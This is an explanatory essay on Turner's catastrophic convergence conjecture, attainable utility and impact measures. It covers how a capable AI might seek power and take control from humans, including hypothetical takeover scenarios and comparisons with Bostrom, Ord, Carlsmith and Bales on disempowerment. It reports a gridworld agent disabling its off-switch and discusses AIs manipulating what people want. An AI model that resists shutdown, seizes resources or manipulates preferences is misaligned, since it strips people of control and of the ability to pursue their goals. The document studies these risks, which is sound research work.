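# Catastrophe as the loss of humans' ability to achieve their goals, and the catastrophic convergence conjecture

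## Goals, attainable utility and the origin of the conjecture

The catastrophic convergence conjecture is a claim from AI safety research about why advanced artificial intelligence might do people great harm. Roughly, the conjecture is that a capable AI system whose goal differs from people's goals will tend to destroy their ability to get what they want, because control over the world helps with almost any goal and the system would have to take that control from humans. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, published the conjecture in February 2020. It relies on an unusual account of catastrophe as the loss of an agent's ability to get what it wants. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a machine. This account depends on what Turner calls attainable utility, which is how well an agent can achieve a given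 goal from its current situation if it pursues the goal as well as it can.

Turner worked on AI alignment, the problem of building capable AI systems whose behavior fits human purposes. The research began with minor side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral dissertation, gives the example of a machine that crosses a room and kicks a credit card under the fridge because its designers never thought to penalize that. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so Turner and others looked for an impact measure, a general rule that flags disruptive actions whatever the task. After the doctorate, Turner spent more than two years on AI safety at Google DeepMind and resigned in June 2026, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner attributed the decision to Google's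 AI deal with the Pentagon.

Designing an impact measure requires explaining what makes an event a big deal. Early in 2018, Turner thought an action has impact when it turns one kind of object into another, such as a vase into shards. A later post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, introduced a method that instead tracks what an agent can achieve. The full explanation followed in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of fifteen illustrated posts that Turner published on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout and finished in 2020. The series opens with the questions of why some things seem like such big deals, whether most agents best achieve their goals by seeking power, and how one might avert catastrophic incentives, and the posts address them in that order. The ninth post, in the part about how agents affect each other, is about the conjecture.

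The work began with a question about human feelings, but the reason for asking it was AI. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) said the aim was to understand why AIs might affect people catastrophically, and that understanding impact was the first step.

### Reward functions and attainable utility

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the field's standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in one of a set of states and the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. In this theory, a reward function $R$ represents a goal by assigning a number to each situation, with higher numbers for situations that serve the goal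 better. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

The last quantity needed is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is far-sighted, while one with $\gamma$ near 0 gives little weight to anything beyond the present step.

Attainable utility, or AU, is then what reinforcement learning textbooks call the optimal value of a state:

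$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

This is the highest expected total discounted reward for $R$ that any policy $\pi$ can earn from state $s$ onward. A policy that earns this maximum from every state is optimal.

Suppose a world has three states, and an agent is in state 1, where it receives no reward. It can move permanently to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or to state 3, which gives 0.2. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Going to state 2 yields 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and going to state 3 yields a fifth of that, 1.8. AU is the value of the best available plan, so the agent's AU in state 1 is 9. If a landslide then destroys the path to state 2, the agent's AU drops to 1.8, although the agent has not moved or lost anything it already had.

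A percentage loss of AU is meaningful only once someone fixes a zero point, so it would be a mistake, or at least premature, to say that the agent lost 80 percent of its ability to achieve its goal. Turner and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the optimal policy. Adding 1 to the reward in every state changes the AU before and after the landslide to 19 and 11.8. The agent behaves exactly as it did before and the loss is still 7.2, but that is now 38 percent. Comparing two agents with different reward functions requires a common scale as well as a zero point.

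AU also describes what an agent could do under the best policy, which may be much more than it will do. A reward function is only a stand-in for a goal. Turner later came to think that treating it as the goal of a trained AI system is a serious misconception, because rewards in training shape how a system behaves but don't guarantee that it will pursue reward. This doesn't undermine the definition of AU, since one can ask how well an agent could do by any standard, but it is more of a problem for predictions about what real AI systems will try to do.

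### Impact as a change in attainable utility

Turner's answer to the question about big deals is that an event has impact on an agent insofar as it changes the agent's AU. *Attainable Utility Theory*, the fourth post in the sequence, expresses this as a question people implicitly ask themselves: "How does this change my ability to get what I want?"

*Deducing Impact* leads up to this answer with examples. A traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are running late and to hardly anyone else. If the sun exploded, almost any agent on Earth would suffer, whatever its goals, but an alien near another star could be unaffected. Impact also depends on what people expected. The explosion would not be news to people who had grown up expecting it, but learning that it wasn't going to happen would be a very big deal to them.

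Readers objected that this is close to a tautology, since nothing is a big deal to someone unless it bears on what they want. Turner agreed that the claim is tautological, but replied that almost all earlier writing on impact had missed it, going straight to broken vases and disrupted environments without acknowledging that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. That seems a fair defense of a research direction, but the definition's value then depends on what one can do with it.

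Other objections were that the definition doesn't match what people feel is impactful. A commenter called Slider gave the example of a taxi driver whose customer names a destination. The address changes everything the driver does next, so it looks impactful, but one address is no better or worse than another. Turner answered that the driver has merely learned something. Another reader imagined a distant planet, beyond anyone's influence, whose joys and sufferings cancel out exactly, and thought that news of its destruction would still feel like a big deal. Turner didn't share that feeling, but had tried out the early posts on about twenty people and conceded that minds may differ here. My ability to get what I want can stay the same through a great upheaval, and some people evidently do count upheaval as impact. But a theory of catastrophe needs the narrower sense that AU captures, in which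 things get better or worse for someone.

Turner rejects the more natural rival view, that impact is how much the world changes physically. Turner argues that jumbling up stars nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but wouldn't matter to us. Conversely, losing one's keys or being on the wrong side of a locked door barely changes the arrangement of matter but rules out many plans. One could weight each physical change by how much we care about it, but Turner replies that this is just a more roundabout version of the AU theory.

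As Turner grants, an event must make some physical difference to matter to anyone. The star example works only because human goals hardly ever concern the arrangement of unreachable stars. An agent that cared only about that arrangement would find the jumbling a disaster, as we should expect if impact happens to agents and their goals rather than to the world as such.

### The attainable utility landscape

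One event can therefore have a different impact for each agent and goal. The AU landscape is Turner's term for the attainable utilities of all agents and goals together.

The three-state world already has one, the opposite reward function, which gives 0.2 in state 2 and 1 in state 3. Its AU in state 1 is also 9, and it stays at 9 after the landslide. If there is no landslide and the agent moves to state 2, AU for the original goal rises from 9 to 10, because the reward of 1 now arrives without delay, and AU for the opposite goal falls from 9 to 2. This is ordinary opportunity cost. Turner proved that in finite, deterministic models with discounting, opportunity cost is absent only if the agent never has a real choice.

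Outside such models the landscape is an informal tool, which Turner introduces through people looking for somewhere to settle. They ask how fertile the soil is and whether there is water to drink, and each question concerns the AU of a different goal. The settlers can raise one AU by cultivating the soil or lower another by polluting the river. Ore in the hills is useless to them until they have the equipment to mine it, so what a place offers depends partly on what the people there can do.

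A flooded forest shows the same thing more starkly. If the ocean submerges a forest, the AU for survival there falls for deer and rises for fish. The goal and the flood are the same for both, so the difference comes from what each animal can do. Survival AU therefore belongs to a particular agent in a place, not to the place itself.

Turner holds that an agent's AU depends on what the agent believes about the world, which may differ from what is really possible. An agent that hasn't heard about the landslide still puts its AU at 9 and feels the loss only when it hears the news, whereas the formula for $V^*_R$, applied to the actual world, gives 1.8 as soon as the landslide happens. The believed figure is the right one for explaining why people feel that something is a big deal. But it could be badly misleading for judging whether people have lost the ability to get what they want, since they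 might lose a great deal before anyone noticed.

### From side effects to power

Everyday life suggests that the AUs of different goals are linked. Reading a paper takes time away from learning woodworking, as Turner and colleagues remark, and going hiking means you can't get to the airport as quickly. Turner and colleagues tested the idea with a method called attainable utility preservation, in which the agent receives the reward for its task minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the total change in the agent's AUs for a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. These goals were generated at random, so they contained no information about which side effects a designer would mind.

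The tests took place in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of square cells. In one of them, an ordinary learning agent went directly to its target and pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner. An agent with the penalty reached the target without trapping the crate. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, whereas we would expect to need an enormous number if the AUs of most goals were unrelated. This is decent evidence that AUs are correlated, at least in grids this small and in episodes of at most twenty steps. Turner later got the method to work in larger environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated moving patterns.

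Another grid contained an off-switch, which would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps. A penalty that counted only *losses* of AU failed to stop the agent from disabling the switch, because doing so causes no loss. It increases AU compared with doing nothing, since an agent that is off can't pursue any of the auxiliary goals. The agent left the switch alone only when the penalty also counted gains and the agent could plan far enough ahead to take the shutdown into account.

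Staying on is therefore useful for nearly any goal, including one chosen at random. Turner says the study of power-seeking developed alongside the work on side effects, from asking how the structure of an environment rewards power-seeking. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals or, in terms of the landscape, attainable utility averaged over many goals. A cash windfall increases power because most of the best plans for most goals can use the money. Keeping a game of tic-tac-toe going also increases it if the player doesn't yet know which final position they will want. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way different goals favor the same means. Turner compares this to the way the fast route to nearly any randomly chosen place on Earth starts at an airport.

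By early 2020 Turner had proposed that an event is bad for people because it reduces what they can attain, and had reason to suspect that most goals reward an agent for gaining power. An agent that gains power by taking land, energy or control from humans lowers their attainable utility, even if it has no wish to harm anyone. Turner conjectured that when a goal at odds with ours leads to catastrophe, it usually does so in this way.

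## Catastrophe defined as lost ability to achieve goals

If events have impact on people by changing their attainable utility, a catastrophe is the extreme case. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) defines a catastrophe for an agent as something that destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. A catastrophe is objective if it does this to many agents with many different goals, and value-specific if it does this only to agents with a particular kind of goal.

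Turner's example of an objective catastrophe is an asteroid striking the Earth. Before the impact, humans, trout and AIs can all survive and look at blue things. Humans and AIs can also build red cubes and promote human values, but trout cannot. After the impact, attainable utility (AU) is low for all of these goals, regardless of who pursues them.

Turner had earlier illustrated the value-specific kind of catastrophe with the Pebblehoarders, alien robots that value collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which the Pebblehoarders consider worthless. The universe now feels empty to them, while a human visitor might not even notice the change. But it's only a catastrophe if the loss is irreparable. A Pebblehoarder that doesn't know it can make new pebbles will despair, even though it can still get what it wants.

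"Objective" here means that the loss doesn't depend on an agent's goals. As with the exploding sun, it can still depend on where the agent is. The asteroid matters to a Pebblehoarder visiting Earth, but not to one at home. The agents also don't have to exist. Smashing a fish tank destroys the ability of fish to live there, even if it has no fish in it.

Even an asteroid impact would not be a catastrophe for every goal. An agent that finds all outcomes equally good loses nothing, though Turner sets such agents aside as contrived. Andrew Sauer, a commenter on the post, gave a less contrived exception, the goal of preventing torture, which the asteroid would achieve very effectively. Turner still thinks that most catastrophes for humans are objective ones, a view that depends on human values being less fragile than they look.

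### Losing control and losing attainable utility

An AI takeover fits neither category neatly. The usual example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it seizes the world's resources, humans and trout lose AU whatever their goals are, but the AI gains AU. Unlike an asteroid, which harms every agent in its way, a takeover affects an agent differently depending on whether that agent ends up in charge.

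Turner makes the same point with the example of a land grab. Suppose I take over your settlement, fortify it and hire guards to keep you out. I now have many options, including leaving and letting you have what you wanted. Your goal is still attainable, but only I can bring it about, and I don't intend to. Even that possibility can disappear later, because once a paperclip maximizer has turned the farmland into factories, nobody can farm it, including the AI.

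The figures in the table below are made up. Each is an agent's AU for its own goal, given how the other agents behave, and 0 means the agent can achieve nothing it wants. The AI wants paperclips in the hostile takeover and wants to give people what they want in the benign one. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the agents have no common scale.

| | Before | After an asteroid | After a hostile takeover | After a takeover by an AI that serves people |
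|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 2 | 3 | 85 |
| Trout | 40 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| AI | 30 | 2 | 95 | 95 |
| Who is in control | People | A few survivors | The AI | The AI |

People lose control whether a hostile or a friendly AI takes over, but only the hostile takeover is a catastrophe in Turner's sense. Survivors of an asteroid strike would still be in control but could achieve hardly anything. Sauer suspected that Turner's "catastrophe" actually meant taking control away from humans, which seemed bound to happen even in the best case, with a friendly AI in charge. Turner replied that building a powerful agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it.

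This works only as long as the AI stays friendly. AU is an expected value, so we can include the risk that the AI turns hostile. If there is a 20 percent chance that it does so as soon as it has taken over, human AU is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 3 = 68.6, which is still better than 60. If the chance is above about 30 percent, people can expect to do worse than before.

Doing worse isn't necessarily a catastrophe, and Turner gives no threshold for "destroys". A fall from 60 to 3 surely qualifies and a fall from 60 to 55 surely doesn't, but a fall from 60 to 25 is unclear. The definition also doesn't specify how many agents must suffer before a catastrophe is objective. These gaps hardly matter for telling asteroids from traffic jams, but they matter more for a conjecture about which goals *tend* to lead to catastrophe, because moving the threshold changes how many outcomes count. Some mathematical models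 of AI risk treat any outcome valued below a chosen number as catastrophic.

### Catastrophe as lost potential

Turner's definition resembles an older one from the philosophy of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) calls a risk terminal if it would kill its victims or cripple them irreversibly, radically reducing "their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". For one person, a life sentence or a permanent severe brain injury would be terminal. An existential risk is terminal for the whole world. It would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen if humanity went extinct, lost civilization for good or ended up in a dystopia it couldn't escape.

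"Drastically" is about as vague as "destroys". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys ways to be more precise. One is to use extinction as a yardstick, so that an existential catastrophe occurs between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{t_1}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{t_2}[V] \;>\; \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{t_1}[V]-\mathbb{E}^{X}_{t_1}[V]\right)$$

The left side is the drop in the expected value of the world. The bracket on the right is the expected value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly at $t_1$, and $\alpha$ is a large fraction below 1.

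Measuring losses against extinction would also help with AU. If extinction puts human AU at 0, the hostile takeover in the table lowers human AU by 57, which is 95 percent of the 60-point drop extinction would cause. Adding a constant to the reward in every state, including states without humans, leaves both drops unchanged, so the percentage no longer depends on an arbitrary zero point. Someone still has to choose $\alpha$, and the comparison is no use to anyone who doesn't think extinction would be very bad.

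Turner's definition, unlike Bostrom's, does not include the word "permanently". Bostrom regards a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as horrible but endurable for humanity as a whole, because people could eventually recover. If such a regime reduced people's reward from 1 per year to 0 for ten years, and life then returned to normal, they would lose a fraction $1-\gamma^{10}$ of their AU, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The loss is 65 percent for a $\gamma$ of 0.9, about 10 percent for 0.99 and 1 percent for 0.999. For far-sighted agents, only lasting losses are catastrophic, which brings Turner's definition close to Bostrom's. But this calculation averages over people who recover and people who don't, and Bostrom adds that the regime could be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

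*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that Ord deliberately doesn't specify how to measure potential. It might be the value of the best future still open to us, or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. This second measure has the same form as AU, with humanity as the agent and moral value as the reward.

Greaves objects to both proposals, using the example of a global totalitarian regime that has a 1 percent chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best possible future is still as good as before, so by that measure humanity has lost almost nothing. Assuming that humanity follows its best policy doesn't help, because the dictator could always resign, and the assumption therefore rules out the behavior that makes permanent dictatorship a disaster. Carlsmith has a similar worry about AI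 systems that hold all the power. Wonderful futures would be "open" to them only in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to him.

This problem would be just as serious for Turner's definition if attainable utility (AU) belonged to humanity as a single agent. It is much less serious if each person is a separate agent who has to take the dictator's behavior as given. In that case, the dictator's AU has risen sharply and nearly everyone else's has collapsed, as in the hostile takeover, and a 1 percent chance of escape adds very little to a person's AU because AU is an expected value. But treating people separately makes them look more helpless than they are. A citizen might be able to achieve nothing while the others stay at home, even if the population could overthrow the regime by acting together.

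A regime or an AI could also make its power permanent before anyone found out. Greaves suggests that the catastrophe then happens when the power becomes permanent, not when people discover it. Carlsmith notes that if existential catastrophe is a fall in subjective expected value, learning that the universe is smaller than you thought could count as one. Both points are further reasons to define catastrophe by people's actual AU rather than the AU they believe they have.

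Bostrom and Turner differ most over whose standards count. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) is concerned with what is ethically valuable, and uses "humanity" for any intelligent life that originates on Earth. If AI systems displaced humans and built a magnificent civilization, that might not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it would be a catastrophe for the displaced humans by Turner's. Bostrom also counts as existential catastrophes futures in which humanity develops extremely advanced technology but never puts it to good use, which Turner's definition excludes if people could have done better all along.

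Bostrom comes closer to Turner when discussing moral uncertainty. He argues that we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so it makes sense to preserve our ability to recognize value and steer the future accordingly. He adds that our values should not become corrupted along the way, a condition missing from Turner's short definition. An AI could raise human AU to 85 by persuading people to want only things that are easy to provide, even though their AU might be 3 by the standard of what they wanted before.

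The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had a similar worry about judging people's lives by whether they get what they want, since people in lasting poverty may learn to want very little. In the 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the one fasting is able to eat.

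AU is likewise about what agents could do, but AU for a single goal depends only on the best available plan. A person with one excellent option has the same AU as a person with that option and a hundred others. Sen would say that their capabilities differ. Their power in Turner's sense also differs if the extra options serve other goals. It would therefore be safer to judge a takeover by people's AU across a wide range of goals than by their AU for whatever they want at the time.

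### Disempowerment

Carlsmith separates two claims that Turner's definition combines. The first is that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all humans, and the second is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone optimistic about what the AIs would do with the future could deny the second. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the right goals, or perhaps the AIs would be conscious and happy. Carlsmith thinks that the rightness of certain goals is a bad reason to expect intelligent minds to converge on them. Thorstad, who disputes the argument that AIs would seek so much power, mentions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that our successors might be wiser than us. The disempowerment would still be a catastrophe for humans in Turner's sense, unless humans themselves wanted such a future, but these possibilities affect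 how bad it would be overall.

Carlsmith is specifically concerned about disempowerment that people don't intend. He thinks sharing power with AIs may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. An AI that took over uninvited and then served everyone well would deny people that choice without causing a catastrophe in Turner's sense. So the figure of 85 in the table may be too high for people who care about making such choices themselves.

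Disempowerment can also mean several things. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three of them, as set out in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024):

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social connections.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

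Incapacitation is the closest to a catastrophe in Turner's sense. Severe, widespread incapacitation entails such a catastrophe for anyone who wants a flourishing life, as nearly everyone does.

Domination doesn't have to be catastrophic. An AI might direct human labor by becoming rich and hiring people, and Bales notes that this could improve those people's ability to live well. Bales would still regard it as domination if the AI wasn't acting for their benefit. This arrangement would be more likely to become catastrophic if the AI had an unbounded goal and tried to get as much work out of people as possible.

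Whether disenfranchisement counts as a catastrophe under this definition depends on what people want. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society here, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for a civilization in which we have no say. People who just want a good life on Earth could still achieve that goal, but people who want humanity to settle the stars would lose nearly all their ability to achieve theirs.

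Bostrom estimates that Earth could support at least $10^{16}$ more human lives, or roughly $10^{18}$ years of life, and that the accessible universe could support at least $10^{34}$ years. Staying on Earth would mean giving up all but one part in $10^{16}$ of that. This would presumably be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, unless what the AIs built was itself valuable. By Turner's definition, it would be a catastrophe for some people and not for others.

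Bales also explains why AI systems could gain power without humans losing any. Unlike illegitimate power over others, which always has a victim, the ability to do things need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. In the table, the AI's AU rises by 65 in both takeovers, but human AU falls in one and rises in the other. If the AI's gain leads to our loss, it must be because of some other factor, such as competition for land or energy.

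### Degrees of catastrophe and a possible loophole

Sauer's main objection was that the word "catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ in severity. An AI whose goal is to harm people is far worse for them than one that takes their resources to make paperclips. Sauer thought that if there were a 90 percent chance that someone was about to release the malicious AI, and a boxed paperclip maximizer could stop it, you should let the maximizer out, even though doing so would make a catastrophe almost certain.

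Turner agreed and said that the term was never meant to pick out the worst possible outcome. We call many outcomes good without thinking them all equally good, and some catastrophes can likewise be worse than others. That seems right about the word's meaning, but Sauer's case also shows that minimizing the probability of catastrophe can be a terrible policy. Suppose the malicious AI would reduce human AU to −1,000, with the other figures as in the table. Keeping the box shut then has an expected AU of 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 60 = −894, while opening it gives 3.

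Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If both AIs would cause existential catastrophes, the rule favors keeping the box shut. But Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb at best, and notes that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that a powerful agent pursuing a goal while avoiding only *objective* catastrophes would still have reason to take power from humans, and might cause roughly the worst outcome for them that didn't count as objective. In the table, for example, it could reduce human AU from 60 to 3 while leaving trout AU at 40. The vagueness of "many agents" is harmless when the definition is only a description, but an AI that looks for loopholes could exploit it if the definition were used as an instruction.

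Turner replied that the concept was just useful for thinking, and that the idea was not to have an AI optimize for avoiding objective catastrophes. In the next post in the sequence, Turner discussed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its own attainable utilities, so nobody has to specify which other agents count. Taking power from humans would increase the AI's ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on gains as well as losses should discourage it. Turner's experiments support this only in small simulated worlds, where no agent was capable of a takeover.

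## Whether human ability is sturdier than human values, and how to measure it

Almost anything is a catastrophe for some conceivable goal. Tying a shoe would be one for an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Another agent might lose everything it cares about if people lose a single game of Go to an AI. If these count as catastrophes, the definition doesn't seem to help identify what people should fear.

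Writing as TurnTrout, Turner replied that such agents are possible but humans aren't like them. Human values may be fragile, but people's ability to achieve them is sturdy as long as they keep their power. Turner therefore expects most catastrophes for humans to be objective.

### Fragile values and sturdy ability

Turner's example of fragility comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Leaving out that single value would make the future nearly worthless by human standards.

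This doesn't contradict the claim about ability, because the two concern different mistakes. Let $R$ be a reward function for everything people value, and let $R'$ be the same function without boredom. Values are fragile if the best policy for $R'$ does terribly by the standard of $R$:

$$V_R^{\pi^*_{R'}}(s) \ll V^*_R(s)$$

Ability is sturdy if the best policy for $R$ still does well after most changes to the world, from $s$ to $s'$, that leave people in control:

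$$V^*_R(s') \approx V^*_R(s)$$

Someone who writes down human values for an AI to pursue has to worry about the first formula. People pursuing their own values don't have to write them down, so the second formula matters more to them.

Turner expects ability to be sturdy mainly because much of what people care about seems roughly additive over time and space. Suppose a thousand towns each contribute 1 to the total value of the world. If a flood destroys one town, the total falls to 999, and people can still improve the others. If the contributions were multiplied instead, losing one town would reduce the total to zero, which is roughly the shoe-tying agent's situation. People also have many sources of value, so they can lose one and turn to the rest.

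The other reason is that people often care more about what the universe is like than about its exact history. Turner argues that if humans had a truly delicate goal, learning that some particular thing had once happened would partially ruin the entire universe for them forever, which "just doesn't sound realistic".

Martín Soto, a commenter on the post, thought it did sound realistic, given how much people regret events like the Holocaust. A past atrocity could be so bad that the total value of the universe stays negative whatever anyone does next. But attainable utility (AU) measures only what can happen from now on. If the past contributes −1,000 and the future can contribute anything from 0 to 500, the total will be negative, but people still have 500 to gain or lose. Soto agreed that the future is still worth improving. The objection weakens Turner's claim about how people regard the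 past, but not the conclusion that they can still create value.

Irreplaceable losses are more of a problem. A parent's most important goal may be for one particular child to grow up, and that child's death is a catastrophe for the parent even if it leaves their money, health and freedom intact. Turner's claim is about humanity's AU over the long term, where such losses are a small part of a large sum, so it may well hold for humanity but not for many individuals.

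Turner also considers a traumatizing event that leaves humans psychologically unable to get what they want but doesn't affect trout or AIs. Turner says this isn't a value-specific catastrophe, though it looks like one, because the traumatized humans would also find it hard to survive, build red cubes or reliably look at blue things. They have lost power whatever their goals are, so human psychology is the delicate thing here, rather than human goals.

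That seems a fair answer, but it narrows the original claim. Turner thinks people can build a better future given energy, resources, time, manpower and competence. Trauma can destroy competence while leaving energy and resources untouched, so what people still own is a poor measure of human AU.

Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, wondered whether human values are really so fragile. Self-determination theory treats autonomy, competence and relatedness as basic psychological needs, and Sotala pointed out that all three look like ways of increasing one's AU. Even boredom might not be an arbitrary preference, because someone who repeats one experience forever does nothing to maintain their ability to avoid catastrophes. Turner found this intriguing and thought it plausible that evolution selected some values because they help people keep their AU, but wasn't sure whether this makes the values simple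 or only the pressures that produced them. The difference matters because someone perfectly safe would presumably still get bored.

### Non-obstruction

Measuring AU for real people is difficult because $V^*$ assumes they follow the best possible policy. Suppose someone's savings are in a safe and they have forgotten the combination. Under the best policy, they enter the right combination on the first attempt, so by this formula they have lost nothing.

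The meaning of "want" is also unclear. When a reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* asked about this, Turner hadn't settled on a meaning but did distinguish wanting from liking. Losing all capacity for enjoyment would be terrible, but not the worst possible loss for someone who also has preferences about the world. Losing the capacity to want things would be more like losing the ability to plan and act. A person who loses motivation has the same $V^*$ as before but will achieve much less.

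In November 2020, Turner proposed a comparison that replaces the best policy with what people would really do. The aim was to explain the appeal of corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. Corrigibility isn't enough by itself. An AI that hurt one random person every day but never resisted correction would be corrigible. Turner suggested that people want corrigibility because they want the AI not to get in their way, whatever their goals turn out to be. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals $S$ if

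$$V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi_{AI}) \;\geq\; V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi_{AI}) \quad \text{for every } P \in S$$

Here $P$ is one of the goals, $\mathrm{pol}(P)$ is the policy a human would follow to achieve it, mistakes included, and $\pi_{AI}$ is the AI's policy. In words, turning the AI on doesn't make people worse at achieving any goal in the set.

In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. The AI can also produce pancakes, which the person can't make alone. The made-up payoffs in the table are 10 for a person's favorite outcome, 5 for their second choice and 0 for their third. The pancake lover and the dog lover both rank donuts second, and the donut lover ranks pancakes second.

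| Original favorite | AI off | AI always makes pancakes | AI adds pancakes to the options | AI persuades everyone to choose pancakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Donuts | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Dogs | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An AI that always makes pancakes obstructs the donut lover and the dog lover. Always providing donuts, or always providing dogs, would also obstruct someone. If the AI instead adds pancakes to the person's options, it obstructs nobody. It doesn't have to know what the person wants, because the person will choose accordingly.

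The persuasive AI leaves every option open, and afterwards everyone is happy with pancakes. If we scored it by the goals people have at the end, it would get 10 in every row. Non-obstruction is measured against their original goals, so this AI does as badly as the one that offers no choice. Turner describes a shopper who asks an AI for advice and ends up with blue shoes no matter what they wanted at first. The AI probably manipulated the shopper, even though nobody forced them to buy anything.

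If no goal in $S$ becomes harder to achieve, no weighted average of people's ability to achieve those goals falls, so a non-obstructive AI can't reduce people's power with respect to $S$. The reverse isn't true, because an AI could raise the average by making some goals much easier and others impossible. Someone also has to choose which goals belong in $S$. Turner would be happy to leave out torture, for example, and any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever turns on an AI.

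Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive depends heavily on what would happen if it were off. If another AI would soon destroy the world anyway, an AI that killed everyone would count as non-obstructive. To avoid this, Turner suggests interpreting the comparison sensibly, for instance by asking what people could achieve by themselves within a month.

A critic raised a harder problem: people might make a terrible choice with the AI off. Suppose they would hastily and irreversibly turn the world into a utopia for fans of 1980s hairstyles. That outcome is excellent for one goal in $S$, so a non-obstructive AI must do at least as well for that goal, even if waiting would be far better for all the others. The AI couldn't even warn people if the warning would lead them to sacrifice a little hairstyle value. Turner suggested tolerating small losses, and the critic agreed that this would solve the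 problem in the likely cases. If the AI only had to preserve 98 percent of each AU, people could spend a few thousand years thinking before committing to a choice.

Turner meant non-obstruction as a way of understanding what people want from an AI, not as a rule for an AI to follow. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyzed it formally alongside a variant of corrigibility that they call shutdown instructability. In their analysis, a vigilant person is roughly one who asks for a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse. They proved that if an AI remains non-obstructive under every change to the person's decisions and values that leaves them vigilant, it must obey shutdown requests.

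### Wants that change

Judging an AI by people's original goals guards against manipulation, but people also change their minds for good reasons. A student who goes to university to get rich and comes to love poetry has suffered a loss by the original standard. If we go by the later goals instead, the persuasive AI looks harmless again. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that measuring alignment by the preferences people express can't distinguish a system that satisfies those preferences by respecting people's agency from one that does so by shaping what they come to want.

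The problem of changing preferences may have no simple fix. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models preference change explicitly, including the AI's influence on it, and compares eight notions of alignment. Each one either tends to cause undesirable influence or makes the AI too averse to risk. Non-obstruction avoids the choice between earlier and later goals if $S$ contains both and the AI leaves both attainable, but it offers no guidance when the AI can't leave both attainable.

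### Empowerment

Turner acknowledges that nobody can actually work out $\mathrm{pol}(P)$ for every goal. Some researchers avoid goals altogether and measure empowerment, which is how much influence a person's actions have on what happens next. Someone with eight buttons that reliably produce eight different outcomes has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment. If all the buttons do the same thing, they have none. The usual definition is the largest possible mutual information between actions $a$ and later states $s'$:

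$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s')$$

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used a related idea to train a coding assistant. A programmer writing routine code has little influence on the result, because the next line is predictable. The researchers used a language model to estimate how predictable the text of human-written programs was after a given point. Without human feedback, the assistant learned to write the longest passage that was still predictable enough and then stop, so that the programmer reaches the next real decision sooner.

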